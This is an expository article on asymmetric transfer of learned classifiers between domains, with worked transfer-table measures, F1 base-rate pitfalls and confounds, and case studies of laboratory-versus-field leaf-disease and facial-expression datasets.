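# Asymmetric cross-domain transfer in learned classifiers: when training in one setting works in another, and when it does not

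## What asymmetric transfer is and how to measure it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs of leaves by disease, chest X-rays into healthy and pneumonia, or recorded statements into true and false. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples. Its developers label each example with the correct class and adjust the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. They then score it on examples kept out of training.

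Those held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training data. As Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) point out in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, the score therefore estimates accuracy only for new samples from the same distribution, while the people who use a classifier often need answers about quite different data. Transfer means using a classifier outside the setting that supplied its training data. Accuracy usually falls, and the size of the drop can depend on the direction of transfer. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on laboratory photographs of leaf diseases scored 11 out of 100 on field photographs, while one trained on field photographs scored 32 on laboratory photographs. Such a difference between directions is called asymmetric transfer.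 It may reflect something about the two kinds of data, or only the number of photographs in each dataset and the way the researchers calculated the scores. Finding out which is often harder than measuring the difference.

### Source, target and setting

The source is the setting a classifier is trained on, and the target is a different setting it is tested on. A classifier's in-domain score is measured on held-out source data, and its out-of-domain score is measured on target data. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define a domain as data drawn from one joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Two domains differ if any part of that distribution differs.

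In domain generalisation, developers use no target data before testing, while in domain adaptation they adjust the classifier to some target data, with or without labels. An adapted classifier's score therefore reflects both the source training and the adjustment. Suresh and colleagues chose domain generalisation, the stricter test, for software that reads facial expressions, because customers of the commercial products can upload any picture they like.

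Datasets also differ in how much the researcher controlled the conditions. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 datasets of skin and pulse recordings into three kinds of setting, and the division works for other subjects too. Laboratory data come from conditions the researcher fixes, such as volunteers watching short film clips while wearing sensors. Constrained elicitation uses a semi-realistic task that the researcher sets, such as a mock job interview. Real-world data come from events that would have happened without the study, such as nurses' hospital shifts, or from images found in ordinary use. Eleven of the 19 datasets were purely laboratory data.

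The setting is only a coarse description of a dataset. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) reports strongly asymmetric transfer even between datasets of the same setting type, and suggests causes that include annotation policy and the size of objects in the frame. Asymmetric transfer between one laboratory dataset and one field dataset may therefore have little to do with the setting.

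### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the inputs, the class frequencies or the link between input and label. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, uses the factors to separate three forms of shift. Take a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and moves to a new hospital.

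- The new scanner produces darker images. P(X) has changed, while the right answer for any given image, P(Y | X), has not. This is covariate shift.
- The new hospital is in the middle of an outbreak. The base rate P(Y), the share of each class, has changed, while pneumonia looks the way it always did. This is label shift.
- The new hospital's radiologists count a faint shadow as pneumonia and the old hospital's did not. P(Y | X) has changed, so the same image now has a different correct label. This is concept shift.

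Covariate shift can harm a classifier even though the correct answers stay the same. Piratla's explanation is that the link between input and label is stable only for some features of the input. A classifier trained on limited data may also rely on shortcuts, which are features, such as a photograph's background, that predict the label in the source but not in the target.

Changed base rates are the easiest form of shift to repair. If a classifier outputs reliable probabilities, one can multiply its odds by the target's base-rate odds and divide by the source's. Suppose half the training images showed pneumonia and the classifier gives a new image an 80% chance, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the odds become 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, and the chance falls to 31%. Concept shift cannot be repaired this way without labels from the target. *Investigating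 the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes it as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is what a classifier estimates. Real pairs of datasets usually differ in all three ways.

### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table lists training settings as rows and test settings as columns. In this invented example, a team trains one classifier on laboratory photographs and another on field photographs, then tests each classifier on both kinds of photograph. There are enough classes that random guessing would have close to zero accuracy.

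| | Tested on laboratory data | Tested on field data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory data | 95 | 40 |
| Trained on field data | 60 | 70 |

The in-domain scores, 95 and 70, lie on the diagonal, and the cross scores are in the other two cells. Published work uses at least four ways to compare the directions.

| Measure | Laboratory to field | Field to laboratory | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
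| Raw cross score | 40 | 60 | Field to laboratory |
| Drop from the source's in-domain score | 95 − 40 = 55 | 70 − 60 = 10 | Field to laboratory |
| Gap to the target's own model | 70 − 40 = 30 | 95 − 60 = 35 | Laboratory to field |
| Relative transfer score | 40 / 70 = 0.57 | 60 / 95 = 0.63 | Field to laboratory |

One way to measure transfer is the gap between a classifier and the target's own model, which is trained on the target setting. By this measure, the laboratory classifier transfers better. It scores 30 points below the field classifier on field data, while the field classifier scores 35 points below the laboratory classifier on laboratory data. By the other three measures, the field classifier transfers better.

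The drop and the gap disagree because they use the in-domain scores on the diagonal differently. The cross scores differ by 20 points and the in-domain scores by 25. Comparing drops adds these two differences (55 − 10 = 20 + 25), while comparing gaps subtracts one from the other (30 − 35 = 20 − 25). The two measures therefore give opposite answers whenever the in-domain scores differ by more than the cross scores, which is common when one setting is much cleaner than the other. The relative transfer score uses the same two cells as the gap but divides one by the other. This reverses the gap's ranking here, because a shortfall of 35 out of 95 (37%) is proportionally smaller than one of 30 out of 70 (43%).

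Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the two differences the source drop and the target drop. The source drop always equals the target drop plus the difference between the in-domain scores (here 55 = 30 + 25). They measured both drops across more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text. For models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variance in the source drop but 6% in the target drop, so much of the apparent fragility came from moving to harder text.

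The source drop can also mislead in the other direction. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports sentiment classifiers that scored higher on a new domain than on their source data. When the training data included noisy tweets, one method's score on Amazon reviews was 1.023 times its source score. This ratio, which is not the relative transfer score, suggests a transfer without loss, but it doesn't measure how much better a classifier trained on Amazon reviews would have done.

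*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, argues for comparing a transferred model with one trained on target data, using wheat fields as an example. Farmers in some regions plant more densely, and crowded wheat heads are harder to pick out whatever the training data, so a fall in score between regions would overstate the effect of the shift. A fair comparison needs as many labelled training examples from the target as from the source, and none of the ten datasets had enough. For four of them, the benchmark uses a model trained on a mixture of source and target data as a compromise.

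The raw cross score is still the right figure for choosing between two finished classifiers for one job. The gap and the relative transfer score are better for measuring how much performance a classifier loses by being trained elsewhere. When those two disagree, as in the invented table, the claimed asymmetry depends on whether one subtracts the scores or divides them.

### Base rates and the constant guess

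Many transfer studies report F1, which depends heavily on the base rate. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

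F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with equal weight for each.

Now take a classifier that has learned nothing and always names the same class. In a test set of n examples, let that class have share p. The classifier gets all pn members of the class right, so TP = pn. It is wrong about everything else, so FP = (1 − p)n, and it misses no member of the class, so FN = 0. Hence

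F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p).

With two classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an F1 of zero on the other class, so its macro-F1 is half the figure above, p / (1 + p). At p = 0.5, its F1 on the predicted class is 0.67 and its macro-F1 is 0.33. At p = 0.8, they are 0.89 and 0.44.

Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, ask what an F1 of 0.8 means on its own. If two thirds of the test set are positive, a classifier can score 0.8 by calling everything positive. Lipton and colleagues proved that this strategy maximises expected F1 for a classifier without information. According to the derivation in *MoVa* (2025), a random guesser that predicts "positive" as often as positives occur has an F1 equal to the base rate, p. Where 19% of examples are positive, it scores 0.19, against 0.32 for calling everything positive. The order reverses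 for two-class macro-F1. The random guesser scores p on one class and 1 − p on the other, which averages 0.5 at any base rate. A macro-F1 near 0.5 on a two-class task is therefore no evidence of transfer.

A difference in class balance alone can produce an asymmetry. Suppose 50% of the laboratory examples and 80% of the field examples are positive, and each classifier labels every example positive when tested in the other setting. The F1 is 0.89 from laboratory to field and 0.67 from field to laboratory, a difference of 22 points even though neither classifier transferred anything. The relative transfer score does not correct for this problem. If a constant guess has a macro-F1 of 0.44 and the target's own model has 0.60, the relative score is 0.74, which looks respectable.

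### Other things that imitate an asymmetry

Unequal dataset size is the most common confound. More training examples usually make a better classifier, so a small field dataset lowers every score in the field row of the table. This includes the field-to-laboratory score and the score of the field's own model, which is the baseline for judging the laboratory classifier on field data. Both effects make the larger dataset look better as a source. If the smaller dataset is still the better source by the raw score, the gap or the relative transfer score, its size is unlikely to be the reason. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) reports an in-domain macro-F1 of 0.90 for one dataset and 0.62 and 0.64 for two others, so some of the loss between datasets may come from source models that were already weak in-domain.

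Classes missing from one dataset distort transfer scores in a different way. A classifier cannot name a disease that was absent from its training data, and it may wrongly predict diseases that the target data does not contain. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) took a network trained on 38 leaf classes and tested it on field photographs of 27 of those classes. Its macro-F1 was 20.73 when it could answer with any of the 38 classes and 27.64 when it was limited to the 27 shared ones, a gain of a third from a change in scoring. Mismatched classes rarely explain all of the loss or asymmetry. The object-detection study counted only the labels shared by each pair of datasets and still found sharp losses and strong asymmetry.

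An easier target raises the raw cross score whatever the source. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on five collections of chest X-rays and tested all 20 ordered pairs. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one. They had first used a fixed network to measure how cleanly the two classes separate in each collection. When they adapted the classifiers to unlabelled target images, transfer towards the more separable collection was better than the reverse in all ten pairs of collections. Without adaptation, it was better in eight of the ten.

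They conclude that the source matters too, because collections with overlapping classes had higher average scores as sources. Some of that pattern comes from how the averages are calculated. A collection's average as a source excludes the collection itself as a target, so an easy collection is averaged over only the harder ones. The average AUC differed by 0.207 between the best and worst targets. Even if the source made no difference, this would produce a spread of 0.207 / 4, or about 0.05, between sources, and the easiest target would look like the worst source. The observed spread was 0.077. The ten correct predictions can also be explained without a source effect, since measures that describe only the target rank the five collections identically and predict the same directions. With five collections, the safest conclusion is that target difficulty has a large effect and the source perhaps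 a small one.

A domain's difficulty as a target and its value as a source are different properties, but the raw cross score mixes them. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for machine-written Chinese text, a detector trained on passages in which a language model had filled in content also worked well on text generated from prompts, but training on prompted text gave poor results on the filled-in passages.

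The last confound is selection. When a researcher tries many models and reports the best score on the target's test set, chance inflates that score, especially if the test set is small. Suppose sixteen models all have a true accuracy of 60% and make independent errors. The best of them will score about 69% on average on a test set of 100 examples, and about 62% on one of 2,500. Transfer to the smaller dataset then looks about seven points better, even though the true accuracies are equal. The difference would be smaller if the models made similar errors. Hossain and colleagues report, for each adapted pair, the highest AUC reached on the target's evaluation data at any point in training. They note that this is the best adaptation can achieve, not an estimate of how a deployed classifier would perform.

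### A controlled comparison

To test whether the direction of transfer itself matters, a team would first restrict both datasets to the classes they share. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) does this for a laboratory collection and a field collection of leaf photographs, which share 21 classes. The study also checks for near-duplicate images across the two collections, since correctly classifying a test image that also appears in the training data would look like successful transfer.

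The team would then draw the same number of examples per class from each setting, for both training and testing, to equalise size and base rates. Repeating the draw would show how much the result depends on the examples drawn. Calderon and colleagues gave all domains within a task the same amount of labelled data, which allowed every domain to serve as both source and target. Hossain and colleagues recomputed their separability measure on class-balanced subsamples, and the order of the five collections held in all ten random draws, but they did not retrain the classifiers on those subsamples.

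The team needs to fix its rule for selecting models in advance. Calderon and colleagues tuned each model on validation data from the source before running it on the targets. *WILDS* uses validation data from a distribution that differs from those of both the training and test sets, which helps to select models that transfer well without using target data. Finally, the team would train a model on the same number of examples from the target. It would report the gap and the relative transfer score alongside the raw scores, with the constant guess for comparison.

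These controls have drawbacks. Cutting everything down to the size of the smaller dataset weakens every classifier in the table. Equalizing class shares may remove a real difference between the settings. If the disease is rare in the field, for example, a balanced test set does not reflect field conditions. Datasets of equal size can also differ in variety, since two thousand images of ten plants hold less information than two thousand images of two thousand plants. Finally, the target's own model may score low because of careless labels as well as hard images.

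Even in a well-controlled table, the two cross scores will differ somewhat because of sampling variation, so the difference itself has to be tested. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of how one kind of training data for language models affects performance on another, uses perfect symmetry as the null hypothesis. It resamples the data many times, recomputes the difference between directions each time, and counts a pair as directional only if the resulting interval excludes zero. A common alternative is to shuffle the entries of the table, but this makes the two directions unrelated, so it can show whether a table is more symmetric than chance would produce, but not whether it departs from symmetry.

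## Leaf diseases photographed in the laboratory and in the field

Many farmers own a smartphone but have no plant pathologist within reach, so researchers have trained classifiers to diagnose crop diseases from photographs of leaves. The most popular training set is PlantVillage, a free collection of 54,306 photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. Its 38 classes cover 14 crops, and each class pairs a crop with a condition, such as "apple with scab" or "healthy apple".

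Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on leaf photographs from the PlantVillage dataset. A CNN detects small visual patterns such as edges and spots and combines them into larger ones. The best of their 60 configurations named the right crop and condition for 99.35% of held-out photographs. PlantVillage often contains several photographs of one leaf, and the researchers kept all known photographs of the same leaf together in either the training set or the test set. Recognising individual leaves therefore probably contributed little to the score.

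They then collected two small sets of outside images, 121 and 119, from an image search engine and other online sources such as agricultural advisory services. Accuracy fell to 31.40% on the first set and 31.69% on the second. Random guessing among the 38 classes would be right 2.63% of the time, so some of what the networks had learned did transfer. When the team told the networks which crop was pictured, which a farmer would know anyway, accuracy on the first set rose to 47.8%, compared with 22.5% for random guessing. With so few images, the 31% figures are only accurate to within about eight percentage points. They may also be slightly too high, because the team reported the best result for each set, and each came from a different configuration.

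Mohanty and colleagues expected that more data, with more variety, would be enough to raise these scores substantially. They tested transfer only from the laboratory to the field, so their experiment provides no evidence on whether a classifier trained on field photographs would have the same trouble with laboratory ones.

### The first tests in both directions

In 2018, Ferentinos published an early test of transfer in both directions between laboratory and field photographs. According to the review *Computer vision for plant pathology*, his classifier reached about 33% accuracy when trained on laboratory photographs and tested on field photographs. The same architecture reached about 68% in the opposite direction. The review attributes the poor generalisation from laboratory images to their plain white backgrounds.

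In 2020, *Fine-Grained Image Classification for Crop Disease Based on Attention Mechanism* reported a similar result for another network, NASNetLarge. Its accuracy was 38.52% when trained on laboratory photographs and tested on field photographs, and 66.85% in the reverse direction, with F1 scores of 34.11 and 60.47. In both studies, the model trained on field photographs scored roughly 30 points higher. But without scores for models trained and tested in the same setting, these results do not show whether field photographs are better training data or laboratory photographs are easier to classify.

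### PlantVillage and PlantDoc

Nalwanga and colleagues report all four scores. They merged six public collections from the United States, Asia and Africa into the Multi-crop Leaf Disease (MLD) benchmark, which has 167,427 images covering 18 crops and 56 classes. For the two-way test they used PlantVillage and PlantDoc. PlantDoc has 2,569 photographs of 13 crops, with cluttered backgrounds and uneven lighting.

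They set aside 20% of each collection as a fixed test set and trained five models on overlapping parts of the rest (five-fold cross-validation). Each model was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They retrained only the later layers. To counter uneven class sizes, they sampled rare classes more often and gave errors on them more weight. The table shows the disease macro-F1 of a flat classifier, which treats each crop-disease pair as a separate class.

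| | Tested on PlantVillage (laboratory) | Tested on PlantDoc (field) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PlantVillage | 98.91 | 11.46 |
| Trained on PlantDoc | 31.87 | 57.37 |

The standard deviation across the five models was below two points in every cell, so variation between training runs does not explain the 20-point difference between the cross scores. The directions compare as follows on the four measures.

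| Measure | Laboratory to field | Field to laboratory | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross score | 11.46 | 31.87 | Field to laboratory |
| Drop from the source's in-domain score | 87.45 | 25.50 | Field to laboratory |
| Gap to the target's own model | 45.91 | 67.04 | Laboratory to field |
| Relative transfer score | 0.20 | 0.32 | Field to laboratory |

Nalwanga and colleagues compare the raw scores and suggest that training on noisy field images produces features that partly carry over to clean ones. The relative transfer score supports this, but the gap in points does not. A classifier trained on PlantDoc scores 67 points below PlantVillage's own model on PlantVillage, while a classifier trained on PlantVillage scores 46 points below PlantDoc's own model on PlantDoc. PlantDoc's own model scores much lower on its dataset than PlantVillage's does.

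Dataset size affects this disagreement. PlantDoc is the better source by the raw and relative scores even though PlantVillage is about 21 times larger, so a shortage of laboratory images cannot explain PlantDoc's advantage. The gap favours laboratory training, but that result might change with more field photographs, because a classifier trained on PlantDoc would probably then score higher on both datasets. If the two improvements added up to more than 21 points, the gap would favour field training too.

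A shortage of images does not fully explain PlantDoc's own score of 57. In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on three million unlabelled crop images, then fine-tuned it separately on each collection. It reached 99.96% accuracy on PlantVillage but only 64.89% on PlantDoc. The PlantDoc result was only 4.3 points higher than that of the same network pretrained on general photographs. The researchers describe PlantDoc as small and noisy, with images scraped from the web.

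*Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification* (Fenu and Malloci, 2022) compared laboratory and field image sets of similar size for coffee and apple. The coffee sets had two classes, with 684 laboratory and 602 field images in each. The apple sets had three, with 630 and 516. All five networks, when trained and tested within a single setting, scored lower in the field than in the laboratory, by 12 to 38 points. MobileNetV2, which did best in the field, scored 12 points lower there on both crops. These tasks have far fewer classes than PlantDoc, but the results suggest that field conditions alone would not produce the 42-point difference between the two in-domain scores in the MLD study.

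The two collections also differ in their classes, which lowers the scores in both directions. Only 27 of PlantVillage's 38 classes had a match in Ho-Lam and Nguyen's PlantDoc test set. If the macro-F1 on PlantVillage averages over all 38, a classifier trained on PlantDoc scores zero on the 11 classes missing from its training data. Its score of 31.87 would then correspond to about 45 on the other 27. A classifier trained on PlantVillage can predict every PlantDoc class, but it can also wrongly predict one of the 11 that never occur in the test set. Excluding those 11 classes from the possible predictions raised the macro-F1 of Ho-Lam and Nguyen's two larger networks by about a third. The two corrections are similar in size, so the class mismatch probably has little effect on the asymmetry.

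The training recipe may have a larger effect. Ho-Lam and Nguyen also trained a ResNet-18 on PlantVillage, but used a different recipe and a smaller test set of 252 images. Its macro-F1 on PlantDoc was 20.94, nearly twice the 11.46 in the MLD study. Dividing 20.94 by PlantDoc's own score of 57.37 gives a relative score of 0.36, which is above the 0.32 for the opposite direction. This calculation mixes two protocols, and the other recipe might have raised the remaining scores too. Still, changing the recipe appears to matter as much as reversing the direction of transfer, which changes the relative score from 0.20 to 0.32.

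The classifier trained on laboratory images often misidentifies the crop as well as the disease. Its macro-F1 for identifying the crop in PlantDoc images was 23.29, compared with 73.91 for the model trained on PlantDoc. Nalwanga and colleagues also tested a two-stage classifier that first predicts the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases. It scored 12.88 when trained on laboratory images and tested on field images, and 34.08 in the reverse direction, so the asymmetry remained.

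### Seven models on AgriPath

The two-way tests described so far all used CNNs. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) tested three families of models in both directions and found that the better direction depends on the family. The benchmark combines three laboratory and nine field collections, with 65 classes from 16 crops. PlantVillage supplies most of the laboratory images and PlantDoc is one of the field collections, so the results are not independent of the MLD study. The team trained the models on a more balanced subset of 28,482 images.

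Two of the seven models, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, are CNNs. Another two, CLIP and SigLIP, are contrastive vision-language models, which are trained to represent an image and its caption by similar lists of numbers. The team left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their image representations. The other three are generative vision-language models, which take an image and generate the diagnosis as text. The team fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. The relative scores in the table always compare a transferred model with a model of the same architecture trained on the target domain.

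| Model | Family | Laboratory to field (macro-F1) | Field to laboratory (macro-F1) | Relative score, laboratory to field | Relative score, field to laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 4.3 | 13.4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CNN | 6.3 | 12.8 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| SigLIP | Contrastive | 13.5 | 19.8 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | Contrastive | 11.0 | 17.4 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| SmolVLM-500M | Generative | 18.3 | 10.6 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
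| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Generative | 23.8 | 15.7 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative | 24.6 | 20.7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The CNNs and contrastive models transfer better from field to laboratory, while the three generative models transfer better from laboratory to field. The other two measures don't show this split. For all seven models, the drop from the source score is larger from laboratory to field, and the gap to the target's own model is larger from field to laboratory. Mooraj and colleagues write that the generative models, too, degrade more from laboratory to field. This is correct for points lost from the source score, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 69.5 points from laboratory to field and 53.1 from field to laboratory, but the generative models do better from laboratory to field in raw or relative scores.

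The CNN result held across the nine combinations of batch size and learning rate that the team used to train each CNN. ResNet-50 scored between 3.5 and 4.8 when trained on laboratory images and tested on field images, and between 8.4 and 15.3 in the other direction. The ranges for ConvNeXt-Tiny were 5.5 to 7.6 and 12.0 to 14.3.

Unequal class coverage could give CNNs trained on field photographs an advantage. The laboratory collections contain only 45 of the 65 classes: 38 from PlantVillage, four of rice and three of olive. A CNN trained on laboratory photographs therefore scores zero on the other 20. A CNN trained on field photographs also scores zero on the orange class, the three olive classes and any other class photographed only in the laboratory.

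The effect of missing classes has a rough upper limit. Macro-F1 averages over the classes in the test set, and the classes that both settings share are the same in either direction, so the highest possible scores differ only because the averages cover different numbers of classes. The field test set has at most 61 classes (all 65 except those for orange and olive) and the laboratory test set has 45, so missing classes could make field-to-laboratory transfer look up to 61/45, or 1.36, times better. The actual ratios are 3.1 for ResNet-50, 2.0 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, 1.6 for CLIP and 1.5 for SigLIP. Missing classes may therefore explain most of the asymmetry in the contrastive models but not in the CNNs. The limit is approximate because a classifier must give images of classes it was not trained on some wrong label, which also lowers its precision on the classes it knows.

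The generative models may be able to name classes absent from the training photographs, because they can write the name of any disease in their pretraining data, including the 20 that have no laboratory photographs. If they cannot, coverage works against the observed direction for them too. The ability to name unseen classes would help them most in transfer from laboratory to field, and cross scores on the shared classes alone would show whether the reversal depends on it.

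Mooraj and colleagues counted an answer as an error if they could not match its text to any class, which further complicates the comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave such answers for 8% of the combined test set after field training and for none of it after laboratory training. If most of these answers were for laboratory photographs, they could account for much of the model's four-point difference between directions. Unmatched answers cannot explain why SmolVLM-500M scored 18.3 in one direction and 10.6 in the other, because 99.9% of its answers could be matched to a class after either kind of training.

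The field scores are also based on few images. Only 20 classes had at least 11 field photographs in the test set, the minimum the team used to compare balanced classes with those that have mostly laboratory images. On the 12 balanced classes, all three model families scored 0.93 to 0.94 on laboratory images and 0.79 to 0.82 on field images. Field photographs were therefore still harder by 0.11 to 0.15 when the numbers of training images were similar. On the eight classes with mostly laboratory images, the gap was wider by 0.146 for the CNN, but by only 0.085 for the contrastive model and 0.076 for the generative one.

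### Backgrounds as a cause

The usual explanation for why laboratory classifiers fail is that they learn shortcuts from the uniform backgrounds. Ho-Lam and Nguyen looked for direct evidence of this in their PlantVillage networks, the best of which had fallen from 99.77% accuracy to 28.57% on PlantDoc. They used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contributed most to the predicted class, and calculated how much of the marked area lay outside the leaf.

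In every example shown, this off-leaf share exceeded 80%. It was high for wrong diagnoses and also for leaves that the network correctly called healthy, so some correct answers may have had little to do with the leaf. The pattern fits shortcut learning, but the evidence is weak because the examples are few and the share depends on how one outlines the leaf. The paper itself calls the measure a qualitative diagnostic. The share also depends on the size of the leaf. If a leaf fills a fifth of the photograph, a map spread evenly over the image would also put 80% of its weight outside the leaf.

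Removing the background is a more direct test. Mohanty and colleagues trained networks on three versions of PlantVillage: in colour, in greyscale, and with everything but the leaf cut away. Their best network had an F1 of 0.9934 in colour, 0.9800 in greyscale and 0.9925 without backgrounds. The leaf alone is therefore enough to classify PlantVillage almost perfectly, although a network trained on the full photographs may still use the background. The team also found strong colour casts in some parts of the collection and corrected them while cutting out the leaves. A network could also use these casts as a shortcut, and removing only the background would leave them in the image.

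If backgrounds were the main problem, the networks trained on leaves alone should have done better on outside images. One of these networks did best on one of the two outside sets, but a network trained on the full colour images did best on the other. Each set had only about 120 images, so neither result is strong evidence.

Fenu and Malloci's results suggest that removing the background can also lower accuracy. On the field photographs of coffee leaves, preprocessing, which apparently consisted of background removal, reduced the accuracy of all three networks they tested. EfficientNetB0 fell from 82.90% to 71.27%, InceptionV2 from 85.36% to 72.93% and MobileNetV2 from 87.02% to 73.30%. The backgrounds may have helped predict the disease in this collection, or the procedure may have cut away diseased parts of the leaves. Because they trained and tested these networks within one collection,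 the experiment does not show how background removal would affect transfer.

Backgrounds are thus a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy from laboratory to field, but none of these studies measured how much of the drop is due to them. The studies also didn't produce attention maps for field-trained classifiers on laboratory photographs. Such maps would show whether these classifiers rely more on the leaf than laboratory-trained ones do.

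### Adding field photographs

Nalwanga and colleagues tested Mohanty's expectation that more varied data would help. When they trained their two-stage classifier on all six collections together, its disease macro-F1 on PlantDoc rose from 12.88 to 39.64, while its score on PlantVillage stayed at 98.87. They conclude that the diversity of training data matters more than model design.

The training pool, however, included PlantDoc's own training images. The model trained on those images alone scored 58.09, so adding more than 100,000 photographs from other collections lowered the score on PlantDoc by 18 points. PlantDoc made up about 1.5% of the pool, and the pooled model also had to choose among 56 classes. The rise from 12.88 to 39.64 may come from the PlantDoc images, from the variety of the other collections, or from both. Training on the other five collections without PlantDoc would separate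 the two effects.

AgriPath also found that mixing laboratory and field photographs in training lowered field scores, but only for some models. Adding laboratory photographs to the field training set lowered the field score of both CNNs and both contrastive models by 2.5 to 4.2 points. It raised the field score of all three generative models, by 1.4 points for SmolVLM-500M, 0.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models that transfer better from laboratory to field are the same ones that benefit from adding laboratory photographs to field ones. This makes the reversal less likely to be an accident of the cross scores, although each difference comes from a single pair of training runs.

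A source can also help without showing any diseases. In *From laboratory to field*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on image collections including cars, birds, flowers, PlantVillage and insect pests, then gave them a few labelled examples of field diseases to learn from. Accuracy rose with the similarity between source and target. The pest photographs have much the same leafy backgrounds, lighting and camera angles as field photographs of diseases. Trained on these, the best model reached 63.95% accuracy with one labelled example per class and 80.13% with five.

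Classifiers trained on field photographs from one place can still need photographs from another. Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, trained 14 CNNs on 1,366 peach leaves from PlantDoc and a set of smartphone photographs, neither of which came from a laboratory. They tested the networks on leaves from a commercial orchard in Spain. Twelve of the 14 did worse there, and the average drop in macro-F1 was 0.211. The network that scored highest on the public photographs fell from 0.849 to 0.548 in the orchard. Part of the difference may be due to the number of classes, since the public set had six and the orchard only four.

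Fine-tuning on fewer than 150 orchard images recovered most of the loss. The best network, an EfficientNetB3 with an added attention module, improved from 0.562 to 0.930. Retraining only the final layers was rarely enough, and most networks needed changes to the earlier layers, which extract visual features.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported accuracies correspond to a test set of 37 leaves. The best network got 30 of them right before fine-tuning and 35 afterwards. The orchard set contained only seven leaves with damage from chewing insects, so one or two of these would have been in the test set. If there was only one, misclassifying it could lower macro-F1 by up to 0.25. The same EfficientNetB3 without the attention module also got 30 leaves right before fine-tuning, but its macro-F1 was 0.811, compared with 0.562 with the module.

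## Facial expressions posed in the laboratory and found in everyday images

Most facial expression classifiers sort faces into seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The "correct" class for each face depends on how the dataset's makers chose the labels. Nobody can check whether the person in a photograph was angry the way a plant pathologist can check whether a leaf has scab, wherever the leaf was photographed.

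### Posed faces and found faces

In most laboratory datasets, actors or volunteers make an expression on request, in front of a plain background and under fixed lighting. The label is the emotion the researcher asked for. A smaller group uses induced expressions. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) describes recordings of people watching film clips, smelling something unpleasant or playing games.

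Everyday datasets mostly come from the web. AffectNet, the largest, consists of faces that three search engines returned for 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages and that annotators then labelled. The images vary in pose, lighting, age and background. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) reports that annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the AffectNet images that two of them labelled.

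Expressions in everyday images are not always spontaneous, since people pose for snapshots and one widely used set, SFEW, consists of film frames. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) tried to separate posed from spontaneous images and found a consistent method only for smiles, which it counted as genuine if the cheeks were raised. But raised cheeks are a doubtful sign of a genuine smile. *The portrait of Dorian Gray* (2025) reports that posed smiles are faster and wider than spontaneous ones, but also that posing affects the upper face, which may explain why wrinkles around the eyes are an unreliable sign of real happiness.

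### Twelve datasets and 132 ordered pairs

Suresh and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer between the two kinds of data. They used six laboratory datasets (JAFFE, GEMEP, CK+, Oulu-CASIA, KDEF and IASLab) and six everyday ones (EmotioNet, SFEW, RAF-DB, Aff-Wild2, FER-2013 and AffectNet). Their main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained to recognise people's faces. They aligned every face by the eyes and converted it to greyscale so that the networks could not rely on colour.

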